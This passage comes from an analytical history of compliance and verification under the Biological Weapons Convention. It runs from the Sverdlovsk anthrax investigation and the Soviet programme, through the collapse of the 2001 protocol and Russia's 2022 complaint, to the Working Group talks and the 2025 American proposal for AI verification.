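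Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues had to reconstruct the outbreak for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) because the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man whom pathologists had examined, which gave 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors. They checked the names against gravestones, hospital lists and notes from 42 autopsies. Interviews with relatives and friends helped establish where patients had been before they fell ill.

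The team had home and work addresses for 66 of the 77 patients, who included survivors, and mapped where each of the 66 had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven were placed in a narrow zone about 4 kilometres long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived there. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

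Meselson and colleagues concluded that the pathogen had escaped from the facility into the air on Monday 2 April. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended classes for military reservists at an army base next to the facility, starting that day. According to weather records, the wind blew along the zone for most of the day but seldom did so during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later.

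Their study established where the anthrax came from, but not what the facility was doing with it. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine, and an accident could also have happened at a lawful defence laboratory. The evidence of a weapons purpose came from Soviet insiders. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. In May 1992, a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause".

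### Defectors and denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Zilinskas dates his escape to March and Leitenberg to late October. According to the British weapons inspector David Kelly, Western intelligence agencies had gathered much worrying information by the mid-1980s, but senior policymakers paid attention only after Pasechnik's testimony. Kelly's *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) gives an unusually full account of what followed.

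In March 1990 the American and British governments asked Moscow to end the programme. They raised it with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Central Committee, collected papers on these discussions. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has published some of them. Leitenberg says that Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew the truth. The documents also show that in 1986 officials discussed a plan to destroy the stocks but keep the rest of the programme as a hedge.

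Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. After more defectors reported that the work was continuing, the United States and Britain pressed Russia into a joint statement in September 1992, known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to admit visitors to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The visits had begun before the agreement, and each side visited the other's sites.

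| Date | Visitors | Places visited | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Four Biopreparat institutes | Officials blocked access to some rooms and gave false explanations for equipment |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Three American sites with a weapons past and one vaccine contractor | Visitors saw remains of the pre-1969 programme and claimed that the United States had mothballed it |
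| October 1993 and January 1994 | American and British | Four Russian sites | Three showed signs of activity since 1975 that peaceful work did not explain, such as space for filling weapons |
| February and March 1994 | Russian | Three American sites and one British company | One American site held a derelict weapons plant from the 1940s, and the British company showed that it had broken no rule |

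The visits gave the Americans and British useful evidence even though their hosts had prepared for them. But disputes over access worsened as attention turned to Russia's military laboratories, which the visitors never entered. Russian negotiators wanted to limit visits to two days and to define each site narrowly, which would have kept visitors out of neighbouring buildings. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes in April 1994. Russia answered in October with a presentation that both countries found inadequate.

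Reciprocity caused trouble in the United States as well. The drug company Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and let Russian visitors into two of its sites only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to do commercial harm, but the episode alarmed the American pharmaceutical industry for years. Evans Medical in Liverpool prepared with help from government advisers and dealt comfortably with Russian requests for access. The contrast suggests that preparation can reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy, at least at a company with nothing to hide.

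Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks. Kelly partly agrees, describing Russia as unwilling to account for its past, but he also blames a lack of collective resolve. The last step in the talks was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state did not answer. The evidence favours Leitenberg on the main obstacle, because it was Russia that refused to open its military laboratories, though the United States and Britain let the process lapse.

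American and European aid later opened many of the former civilian institutes and helped convert them to peaceful work. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Russian officials were again saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. Zilinskas fears that the weapons work could resume, citing a 2012 essay in which Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" technology among the foundations of future weapons. The reference is troubling but vague, and does not show that a new programme exists.

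### Why Moscow signed and cheated

The records of the original decision remain secret. The party papers that Leitenberg obtained begin in 1986, and the Biopreparat scientists who wrote memoirs or gave interviews lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made it. Their accounts are better evidence of how the programme worked and who argued for it than of what Brezhnev and his generals believed.

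One explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe Nixon. A Soviet delegation visited former American weapons buildings in August 1972, while workers were converting them for cancer research, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had said in briefings that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Some of the scientists found this claim crude even then. The senior intelligence officials who saw the raw reports probably knew the claim was false, but they may not have told others.

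American deception may have deepened the distrust. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that the United States had kept a secret offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the programme called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The book also suggested that the deception may have led to a great expansion of anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans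 for germ warfare* (2012).

Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that the operation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with former officials and on party papers that never mention the operation. Those papers were written fifteen years later, so the omission is weak evidence, and the false reports did reach Moscow while Soviet leaders were making the decision. But a secret Soviet decree of 1967 had already called for preparations to match the then real American programme. Ovchinnikov's argument was also about what the Americans might do with new science, so it did not depend on a double agent. The deception could therefore have enlarged one part of the Soviet programme without being the reason the programme existed.

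A security dilemma better explains why the expansion began than why it persisted. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American weapons site between 1971 and 1992, yet the programme continued throughout. If fear of the United States had been the main reason for the programme, two decades without such a discovery should have weakened the case for continuing it.

The interviews and memoirs more strongly support explanations based on scientific and military interests. Almost all the former weapons scientists described Ovchinnikov as the most influential promoter of the expansion, and several said that he cared less about weapons than about power and money for biology. He reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, though the remark may have been invented. Scientists have an obvious reason to remember themselves as wanting only research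 funds. Still, the account fits Zilinskas's report that Brezhnev left military decisions largely to the defence ministry. The ministry tended to copy American technology, and its intelligence officers often exaggerated American strength to win money for new weapons.

The generals' plans for using biological weapons are less clear. Zilinskas suggests that they may have wanted to infect Americans who had survived a nuclear war. Leitenberg's evidence counts against this as a working plan, because the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska. Europe and China were within range. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and many of the former scientists named China as the target, but these were educated guesses.

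Moscow could have pursued the programme without signing the BWC, but staying out would have invited suspicion, while joining exposed no laboratory to inspection. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for the decision. Even the Sverdlovsk outbreak brought no concerted international response. The low risk of discovery made cheating look safe, but it does not explain why anyone wanted the weapons. The American and British governments confronted Gorbachev about the programme in 1990, but the work went on until at least 1992. Gorbachev was losing control of the country, and Soviet officers habitually lied to him about the programme. The same officers later kept their posts despite Yeltsin's promise to dismiss them.

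## Two attempts to check compliance: the 2001 protocol and the 2022 complaint

The visits to Russian laboratories in the early 1990s depended on a private arrangement among three governments. While that arrangement was breaking down, the members of the BWC were trying to write permanent rules for checking every member's compliance. In 1991 their Review Conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible methods. The experts considered remote methods, such as declarations, and on-site methods, such as inspecting equipment or taking samples. In 1993 they reported that some of these could be useful, especially in combination.

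In 1994 a special conference asked a new Ad Hoc Group of member states to write a legally binding protocol. The group's mandate called for measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Negotiators spent the next six and a half years trying to reconcile those two aims. By early 2001 their draft still had about 1,400 brackets around disputed wording. On 30 March the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, offered a 210-page compromise, which delegates called the composite text. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that he said he meant it to make "all delegations unhappy".

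### How the protocol would have worked

Each state would first have declared any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date the BWC took effect for it, and its defensive work during the ten years before the protocol took effect. China wanted the first period to start in 1925 so that it would cover Japan's wartime programme. Each state would then have submitted an annual declaration covering its biodefence programme, its highest-security laboratories, certain vaccine plants and other sites that worked with listed pathogens.

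Size limits exempted the least relevant sites, such as high-security laboratories with less than 100 square metres of working space. A state that was a year late with its first declaration would have lost access to other states' declarations. These details come from *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), an article-by-article assessment by three British academics who supported the protocol.

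A new international organisation would then have sent staff to some of the declared sites. It could have made up to 120 visits a year worldwide, 60 to 90 of them to sites chosen at random. No country would have received more than seven random visits in a year, and every country with declared sites would have received at least two in five years. The host would have decided how much the visitors could see. If it refused a request, the visitors could not have mentioned the refusal in their final report, a rule that frustrated some delegations.

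If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, another state could have asked for a written explanation, due within 30 days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, a meeting would have followed, and the head of the organisation could then have suggested that the declaring state invite a visit. If no invitation came within 21 days, the matter would have passed to an Executive Council of 51 states, which could have ordered a visit by a two-thirds majority if it failed to reach consensus.

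A state that suspected a violation of the BWC itself could have requested an investigation. Western governments generally wanted investigations to start unless the council voted to stop them, while many developing countries wanted the council to approve each one first. Tóth combined the two methods, making it easiest to start an investigation when a state said it had been attacked. All majorities in the table are of council members present and voting.

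| What the requesting state suspects | Where | When the investigation would go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Use of biological weapons | On its own territory | Unless three-quarters vote against |
| Use of biological weapons | On another state's territory | Unless a simple majority votes against |
| An outbreak linked to banned activity | On its own territory | Unless two-thirds vote against |
| An outbreak linked to banned activity | On another state's territory | Only if a simple majority votes in favour |
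| Banned activity at a particular facility | At that facility | Only if a simple majority votes in favour |

No state would have had a veto, which was the greatest difference from Article VI of the BWC. But the state under investigation would have had the final say over access, and investigators of a human outbreak would have been limited to an area of 1,000 square kilometres unless the host agreed to extend it.

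Had the draft protocol been in force when the Sverdlovsk outbreak occurred in 1979, another government would have needed a council majority and evidence beyond press reports to start such an investigation. Moscow could have kept the investigators out of the military facility. But most of the evidence that Meselson's team later used was in the city itself, where investigators might have collected it within months instead of thirteen years later.

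### The American refusal

The Ad Hoc Group began its last scheduled session on 23 July 2001. Two days later the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the composite text "even with changes". George W. Bush's new administration had reviewed the draft and found 37 problems, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

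Mahley argued mainly that the protocol would not catch cheats. In his speech, printed in full in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he compared biology with chemistry. The materials for chemical weapons come from a limited number of easily recognised plants, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any biological facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of these facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. The declarations would therefore cover a nearly random selection of relevant sites, and visitors would see a random sample of those. Most visits would also take place in the countries least likely to cheat, because they had most of the laboratories.

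A rough calculation supports him on random visits. Suppose a state declares 100 sites and receives seven random visits a year. A given site then has a 7 per cent chance of a visit each year and about a 30 per cent chance over five years. If only one visit in ten to a site hiding a programme uncovers anything, the chance of discovery over five years is about 3.5 per cent. In the earlier two-state example, a state with much to gain from hiding a programme would be deterred only if the chance of detection exceeded one quarter. These numbers are illustrative. An undeclared site would be even less likely to be discovered, because random visits go only to declared sites.

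Mahley went further and claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. The visits to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994 count against this, because the visitors found signs of weapons work. But defectors had told them where to look, so their success supports targeted visits more than random ones. The protocol also provided for targeted visits and investigations. Mahley himself called the power to examine disease outbreaks important and complained that some states wanted to restrict it.

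His other objections were about secrecy. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so it had the most to lose from openness. Complete declarations of biodefence work would expose sensitive information, but a cheat could use any exceptions to hide a weapons programme. Companies also had secrets, since a plant's capacity could reveal the size of a market and the layout of ordinary equipment could show a competitor how the company kept its costs down. The draft let hosts protect such information, but Mahley feared that a company that did so would look guilty and that rivals would spread false allegations about it.

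Because the host controlled access, an American company or army laboratory could have closed off any area to protect its secrets, and a guilty laboratory could have done the same to avoid detection. This weakens the objection about secrets but strengthens the one about detection, and no change to this rule alone could have satisfied both. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security. Mahley concluded that no changes to the draft would solve the problem.

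### Secret biodefence projects

Six weeks after Mahley's speech, on 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed some of the secret projects the United States had been protecting. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from equipment on open sale, to find out whether terrorists could do so without attracting attention. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test the American vaccine against it. Officials told the newspaper that all the work was defensive, and that the need to keep such projects secret had been a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

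The bomblet was the hardest project to defend. The exception in Article I for protective purposes covers agents, but not weapons or equipment designed to deliver them for hostile use. American officials could reply that a model built to study a threat is not designed for hostile use. A foreign government that discovered the bomblet would have had to trust them, and American officials would hardly have been reassured by the same explanation from Russian officials. The United States had also left the projects out of its yearly reports to the other BWC members.

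These disclosures show that the United States' concern for its biodefence secrets was real, and that some of those secrets were the kind of activity the protocol's supporters most wanted states to explain. They do not show that the United States had a weapons programme.

### What the allies answered, and what others wanted

Mahley judged the protocol by whether it would uncover secret programmes, but its supporters set a lower standard. Australia accepted that no treaty could provide "absolute verification" but thought this one would make cheating harder and considered its protections for secrets adequate. The European Union rejected the view that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. James Leonard, who had negotiated the BWC for the United States, told a congressional hearing two weeks before Mahley's speech that the protocol was imperfect but would improve American security,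 according to International Information Programs (2001).

American officials who had worked on the subject also disagreed. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the previous administration, under Bill Clinton, would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

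More recent work favours the supporters' standard. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, accept that nobody can verify all biological research. They propose combining several kinds of evidence and allowing for answers between yes and no. Under this standard, a visit that is unlikely to find a weapon may still be worthwhile if it makes a false declaration harder to sustain. But Mahley reasonably argued that a weak system might direct the world's attention to harmless places.

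The protocol might have failed even if the United States had supported it. China, Iran and several other developing countries objected to the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western states that coordinates controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. They wanted rules agreed by all treaty members, with a way to challenge a refusal to sell. China said that once the protocol was in force, any controls inconsistent with it should be changed or abolished. Italy asked whether any government would let an international body overrule its decision to refuse a sale on security grounds. Tóth reported on 11 May, eleven weeks before the American announcement, that the two sides were still "very far apart".

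States also disagreed over compulsory visits to clear up doubts about declarations. The European Union considered the visits essential, while China and Iran opposed them. Russia wanted precise definitions of terms such as "biological weapon", but some delegations feared that a definition would create loopholes in the BWC's broad ban. Iran wanted the protocol to take effect only after 50 countries with advanced biotechnology had ratified it, which would have allowed any one of them to block it. Tóth had proposed requiring 65 ratifications from different regions, so that no single country could block it.

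*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) reports that by the first days of the July session, more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed the composite text as the basis for a final decision. Iran had also said it was ready to discuss the text. This support fell short of acceptance, and *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen 2001) reports that some diplomats suspected a few delegations of endorsing the text to win easy credit because they expected the Americans to reject it. The dispute over exports might have ended the negotiation a few weeks later if the United States had not ended it first.

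The remaining states could have finished the protocol without the United States but chose not to. Diplomats said that an agreement would be meaningless without the country with the largest biotechnology industry, and that Russia and China would probably stay out as well. The delegations spent the last three weeks trying to write a report on the failed negotiations. They agreed on most of it, including a statement that the group's mandate was still valid. Cuba and Iran then insisted that the report name the United States, which refused, and the session closed early on 18 August without a report.

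In December 2001, members suspended the Review Conference that was supposed to consider the protocol, with parts of its final declaration still in dispute, according to the Acronym Institute. The United States remained reluctant to discuss verification for more than two decades, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. The old mandate still formally exists. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that creating the present negotiating body did not replace or change it.

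### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

Without a protocol, a state that suspected another of a violation still had only Articles V and VI. Russia used both in 2022. In March, soon after it invaded Ukraine, its defence ministry alleged that Ukrainian laboratories had been developing components of biological weapons with American money and had hurriedly destroyed the evidence. The United States had openly supported Ukrainian laboratories since an agreement in 2005, under a programme first set up to secure weapons and materials left over from the Soviet Union. It said the money paid for safer laboratories, disease surveillance and peaceful research.

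In 2022 Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V, and BWC members met in Geneva that August and September. It was the second such meeting in the treaty's history. The first, in 1997, dealt with Cuba's claim that an American aircraft had dropped crop-eating insects over the island, and it reached no firm conclusion. At the 2022 meeting, Russia presented documents and a list of questions, and the United States and Ukraine answered that the work was peaceful. The meeting ended without a finding because that required consensus among the members, including Russia, the United States and Ukraine.

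Russia then became the first state to invoke Article VI. It asked the Security Council to set up a commission of the Council's fifteen members to investigate. On 2 November 2022, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

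Russia's documents showed that Ukrainian laboratories held dangerous pathogens and that the United States had paid for some of the work on them. Neither government had hidden this, and public health laboratories in many countries keep such collections. The destruction of samples also had an innocent explanation, since the World Health Organization said in March 2022 that it had advised Ukraine to destroy high-threat pathogens so that the fighting would not release them. Russia also cited an American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes, but a patent does not show that anyone built the device or that anyone in Ukraine planned to use it. Russia did not produce a weapon, an order to make one or a stock of pathogens too large for peaceful work. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Council in March that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

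She also said that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. The allegations failed for lack of evidence and votes, and no independent body inspected the laboratories. The ten abstentions cannot be read as a judgment on the allegations, since a government might abstain because it doubted the evidence, distrusted a commission of diplomats or wanted to avoid offending either side.

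The protocol might not have given Russia its investigation. A request to examine particular laboratories would have needed a majority of the Executive Council, and Russia persuaded only one other member of the Security Council. Some states that abstained might have preferred trained inspectors to a commission that included the accuser, but sending any inspectors into a war would have been difficult. The protocol would probably have been more useful before the war. If Ukraine and the United States had joined, years of declarations and perhaps a few visits would have left a record from a neutral source. Mahley had feared that inspections would encourage false accusations, but in 2022 the United States had no inspection record to help it answer an accusation it considered false.

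### American judgments of four countries

The United States also makes accusations. Each year the State Department publishes its judgment of whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. It prepares the report with the agreement of the intelligence agencies and after consulting the defence and energy departments and the military chiefs, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019). Under the BWC, the 2018 edition discussed only Russia. The April 2025 edition has separate sections on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia (U.S. State Department, 2025).

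The strength of the wording varies by country. A measure before the U.S. Congress quotes the 2021 edition as saying that Russia "maintains an offensive BW [biological weapons] program" and is violating Articles I and II. The department made the same charge against North Korea that year. It was more cautious about China in 2022, when it said that Chinese activities with both peaceful and military uses "raise concerns" and that China had carried out offensive work until 1987, three years after joining the BWC, according to The Washington Times (2022).

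According to The Washington Times (2025), the 2025 edition added that the Chinese military was using artificial intelligence in biological and toxin research with possible military applications. It also expressed concern about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran. The use of AI is little evidence of the research's purpose, since vaccine developers use the same tools. Research with possible military applications also includes ordinary biodefence.

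All four governments deny having biological weapons programmes. According to the Arms Control Association, China says it has always complied with the treaty and never had an active programme. Outsiders cannot easily decide between these denials and the American findings, because the public report omits most of the intelligence behind the findings. The intelligence agencies' record does not settle the matter either, since they were right that the Sverdlovsk anthrax came from a military facility but wrong, before the 2003 war, that Iraq still had biological weapons.

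The Soviet past and the closed military laboratories make suspicion of Russia reasonable, but they are not evidence of what those laboratories do now. Much of the public complaint about China concerns missing information about the past, which Beijing could supply without letting in inspectors. By 2022, Chinese officials had refused for a second year to meet American officials about it. If the American account is correct, a full answer would require China to admit to a programme that it says never existed.

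## The treaty talks since 2022 and the American offer of AI verification

Within weeks of the Security Council vote on Ukraine, BWC members held their 2022 Review Conference and put verification back on the agenda after 21 years of deadlock. They created a Working Group, open to every member, to work on "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", according to the mandate quoted in the group's draft report. The word "possible" left open whether a new treaty would follow.

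The conference gave the group 15 working days a year for four years and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025, but the group missed that date. As of early October 2026, it has not adopted a report and has only five days of negotiation left, from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

### Seven topics and three new bodies

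The seven topics are cooperation in peaceful biology, new science and technology, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for members exposed to a biological attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. The 2022 consensus depended on a promise to do more for peaceful cooperation under Article X, as Richard Guthrie explains in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Some delegations insist on equal prominence for cooperation and science advice, so the drafters keep the two texts parallel, sometimes down to the order of the paragraphs.

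The draft would set up three bodies.

| Body | Work | Members | Unsettled after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology advisory mechanism | Reviews new science and advises governments on what it means for the treaty | A large Review Group, a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, and temporary groups on single subjects | The role of consensus |
| International cooperation and assistance mechanism | Supports peaceful projects under Article X, with its own fund | An Advisory Group of all BWC members and a small Steering Group | Who may give money, and what say donors receive |
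| Open-ended working group on compliance and verification | Develops ways to check compliance | All BWC members | The legal force of any measures, and a small part of its agenda |

Members now review new science only briefly, at Review Conferences. In August 2026, delegations accepted wording under which the Review Group would report every year and its experts would serve as individuals. Delegations had argued for months about who should replace an expert who leaves, because an expert whom a government could replace would seem to be that government's representative. In August they left the choice to the members collectively.

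Delegations also disagree about whether the experts must report by consensus or may submit a report that sets out each view. A consensus rule could let one expert block a warning about a new design tool even if all the others thought it justified.

The draft provides only for further talks on verification. During a debate about the cooperation fund, several delegations pointed out that a BWC organisation able to run the fund would be at least a decade away, even if negotiations on a new legal instrument began at once.

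### Green text, yellow text and the 93.5 per cent

The chair, Ambassador Meyer, colour-codes the text to track progress. Delegations have accepted green text in a formal session and yellow text only in informal talks. Uncoloured text is still open, and square brackets enclose wording that some delegations reject.

Even green text remains provisional until the group adopts the whole report, because delegations trade one paragraph for another. A delegation might accept wording it dislikes on science advice in return for a paragraph on cooperation, and it would have conceded for nothing if that paragraph were later removed.

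About half the text was green when the December 2025 session closed. Green and yellow text together made up 75 per cent by the end of the next session, in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The support unit put the combined share at 93.5 per cent after the August session.

That figure overstates how close delegations are to agreement, because it measures the amount of text, and much of what remains concerns decades-old disputes. Early in the August session, Meyer set aside three of the hardest subjects (the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, and sanctions) so that work could continue on the rest. Yellow text is also less secure than it seems. On the first day, delegations refused to confirm several paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. Meyer questioned the point of sending diplomats to those talks and closed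 the meeting early.

The talks moved faster after Meyer divided the disputes among small groups. By Friday, delegations had accepted the whole section on confidence-building measures and most of the agenda for the future verification group. Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study one paragraph.

### A three-day meeting that lasted one day

Members also hold an annual meeting to manage the treaty's business. The December 2025 meeting was scheduled for three days but closed on the first. According to The Trench, a blog by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, Russia blocked the agenda. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), however, records that members adopted the agenda but failed to agree on the programme of work and the rules of procedure. Without rules they could not hold a full debate, so delegations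 submitted their speeches in writing.

CBW Events confirms that Russia raised the objections, as it had in the two previous years. They concern the role observers may play, including their right to speak. Applicants for observer status in 2025 included the European Union, the World Health Organization and Israel. About a dozen delegations spoke about the dispute, and none explicitly supported Russia. The dispute has kept members from properly discussing the support unit's work or the treaty's finances since 2022.

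Russia had also stopped an attempt to move faster. In 2024 many states wanted a special conference in 2025 to create the science and cooperation bodies without waiting for the rest of the package. Russia objected, citing its own reading of the Working Group's mandate. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, set out a different reading in a joint paper, but the conference would have decided by consensus and so could have achieved nothing without Russia.

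Some of Russia's objections have a clear rationale. Russia wants the text to separate voluntary steps from obligations, because the wording may end up in a Review Conference decision. It also wants to keep peaceful cooperation under Article X separate from emergency help under Article VII. Most delegations think the two overlap, since a laboratory that diagnoses natural outbreaks can also diagnose deliberate ones. Russia opposed naming the UN disarmament office as the home of the cooperation fund, arguing that the text would need changing once the BWC had its own organisation. It has also proposed that states report on their military laboratories abroad, which relates to its complaint about American-funded work in Ukraine.

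In December 2025 Russia spoke more often than any other delegation. Guthrie, who was in the room, could not tell whether it was trying to improve the text or use up the time. The blocked annual meetings are stronger evidence of obstruction, because Russia kept up its objection for three years even though this prevented all other business.

Iran has repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation supported. It also argued that biological advances with a significant chemical component belong under the Chemical Weapons Convention rather than the BWC. Guthrie answers that if the chemical treaty's members reasoned the same way, research that combines the two fields would escape both treaties. A week before the August session, Iranian and Russian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums, including the BWC.

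### Who may decide between Review Conferences

A few delegations want the new bodies to decide everything by consensus, which they see as the basis of cooperation among states. Others reply that this gives every government a veto. Guthrie notes that the consensus rule helped end the protocol talks in 2001, when some delegations wanted to continue without the United States. He wonders whether the diplomats now defending the rule know what their predecessors said about it then.

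Meyer has tried to limit the problem during drafting by disregarding any amendment that only one delegation supports, as Canada suggested. "Consensus here is not a veto", he told the group. But his practice applies only to amendments, and a single state can still refuse to adopt the finished report.

The powers of the annual meeting matter for a similar reason. If only a Review Conference can appoint experts or start a temporary group, one failed conference could stop the work for five years. Members avoided this when the 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a work programme, because it passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which agreed on one. Keeping such powers with the Review Conference, as some states want, would give up that second chance. But a stronger annual meeting would not help much if Russia continued to block its rules of procedure.

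### Binding rules and outside money

Some delegations argue that verification must be legally binding to work, while others favour a binding core with voluntary measures around it. In August 2026 the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events, which does not record the American reasons. The American case against the 2001 protocol would support the same caution now, since Mahley argued that binding declarations and visits would fail to catch violators and would expose the secrets of those who comply.

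China takes the opposite position in public. Its arms control policy paper of November 2025 calls for a legally binding protocol with effective verification. China gives up little by calling for this while the United States resists such a treaty. In 2001 China opposed compulsory visits to clear up doubts about declarations, so its present position would be more convincing if China said which visits it would now accept.

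States also disagree about what a verification system should cover. In February 2026 the United States proposed concentrating on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations objected, some because other articles also contain prohibitions and some because they wanted Article X included. If it were, a country refused a purchase could accuse the seller of a breach before the same body that examined suspected weapons work. That would appeal to importers, and it gives exporters a reason to want a short list. In August a Dutch diplomat proposed wording that drew on Article I, and delegations accepted almost all of the remaining list.

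The American objection to outside donors is harder to explain. The draft would let the cooperation fund accept money from sources other than BWC members, such as the European Union. In August every other delegation that spoke on the point favoured a wider choice of donors. The Netherlands warned that it would be unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. The EU already helps pay for BWC work and was among the donors that brought 33 experts from developing countries to the August session. Guthrie thought the United States had not made its concerns clear and appeared to have changed its policy.

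The United States may worry that donors would have too much influence, though CBW Events does not report it saying so. In February, delegations discussed letting donors observe the Steering Group if they gave at least 10 per cent of the annual target, or 20 per cent for donors that are not BWC members. Some thought this gave funders too much influence, while others doubted that donors would pay without it.

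Poorer members have already made a concession on the fund. India recalled that the original idea was to finance it from the dues all members pay, and that supporters gave this up to win agreement on voluntary gifts. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund. South Africa said that its financial rules made voluntary gifts difficult but would allow it to pay dues. Dues would probably provide only a small sum, however, because members would have to set the budget by consensus. Guthrie suggests judging the mechanism by whether it brings in new money or only redirects money that donors would have spent anyway.

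Other American positions have changed with the administration. The United States now wants to delete references to fair geographical and gender representation among the experts. In 2022 it supported endorsing the Tianjin Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct, but in August 2026 it proposed removing the sentence that mentions them.

### The quarrel over refused exports

Some importing states say that economic sanctions, which they call "unilateral coercive measures", and refused export licences break the promise of peaceful exchange in Article X. Exporting states answer that they must judge for themselves whether a sale could help a weapons programme. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, observes that without a protocol or an institution, each state interprets for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance.

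Suppose a health ministry orders a large fermenter for a vaccine plant and the seller's government refuses an export licence. That government may be relying on intelligence it cannot publish, and the ministry cannot prove that nobody will ever misuse the machine. A third country cannot tell whether the refusal prevented a weapon, enforced an unrelated sanction or protected the exporter's lead in biotechnology. A review procedure would help only if the exporter disclosed its reasons, and exporters do not want an outside body to judge those reasons.

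India and Norway led the search for wording in August, drawing on earlier Review Conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their proposals included voluntary reporting. On the last day, delegations accepted a paragraph on "restrictions and/or limitations" after the drafters rewrote it to recall what earlier conferences had agreed, though one of its two sub-paragraphs remained unresolved. Old language is easier to agree on because each side can keep its own reading of it, but for the same reason it is unlikely to change how any government handles an export licence.

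### Trump's offer

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He also blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on reckless experiments abroad, alluding to the disputed theory that the virus came from a laboratory. His remarks on the BWC took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan for the effort.

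The next official version was less specific. In a statement prepared for the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 22 October, the United States (2025) invited other countries to join it in developing a "suite" of trustworthy tools, especially AI, for enforcement, verification and implementation. A suite of tools could mean almost any software that helps a government carry out the treaty, whereas a single system that judges compliance would in effect be a new institution.

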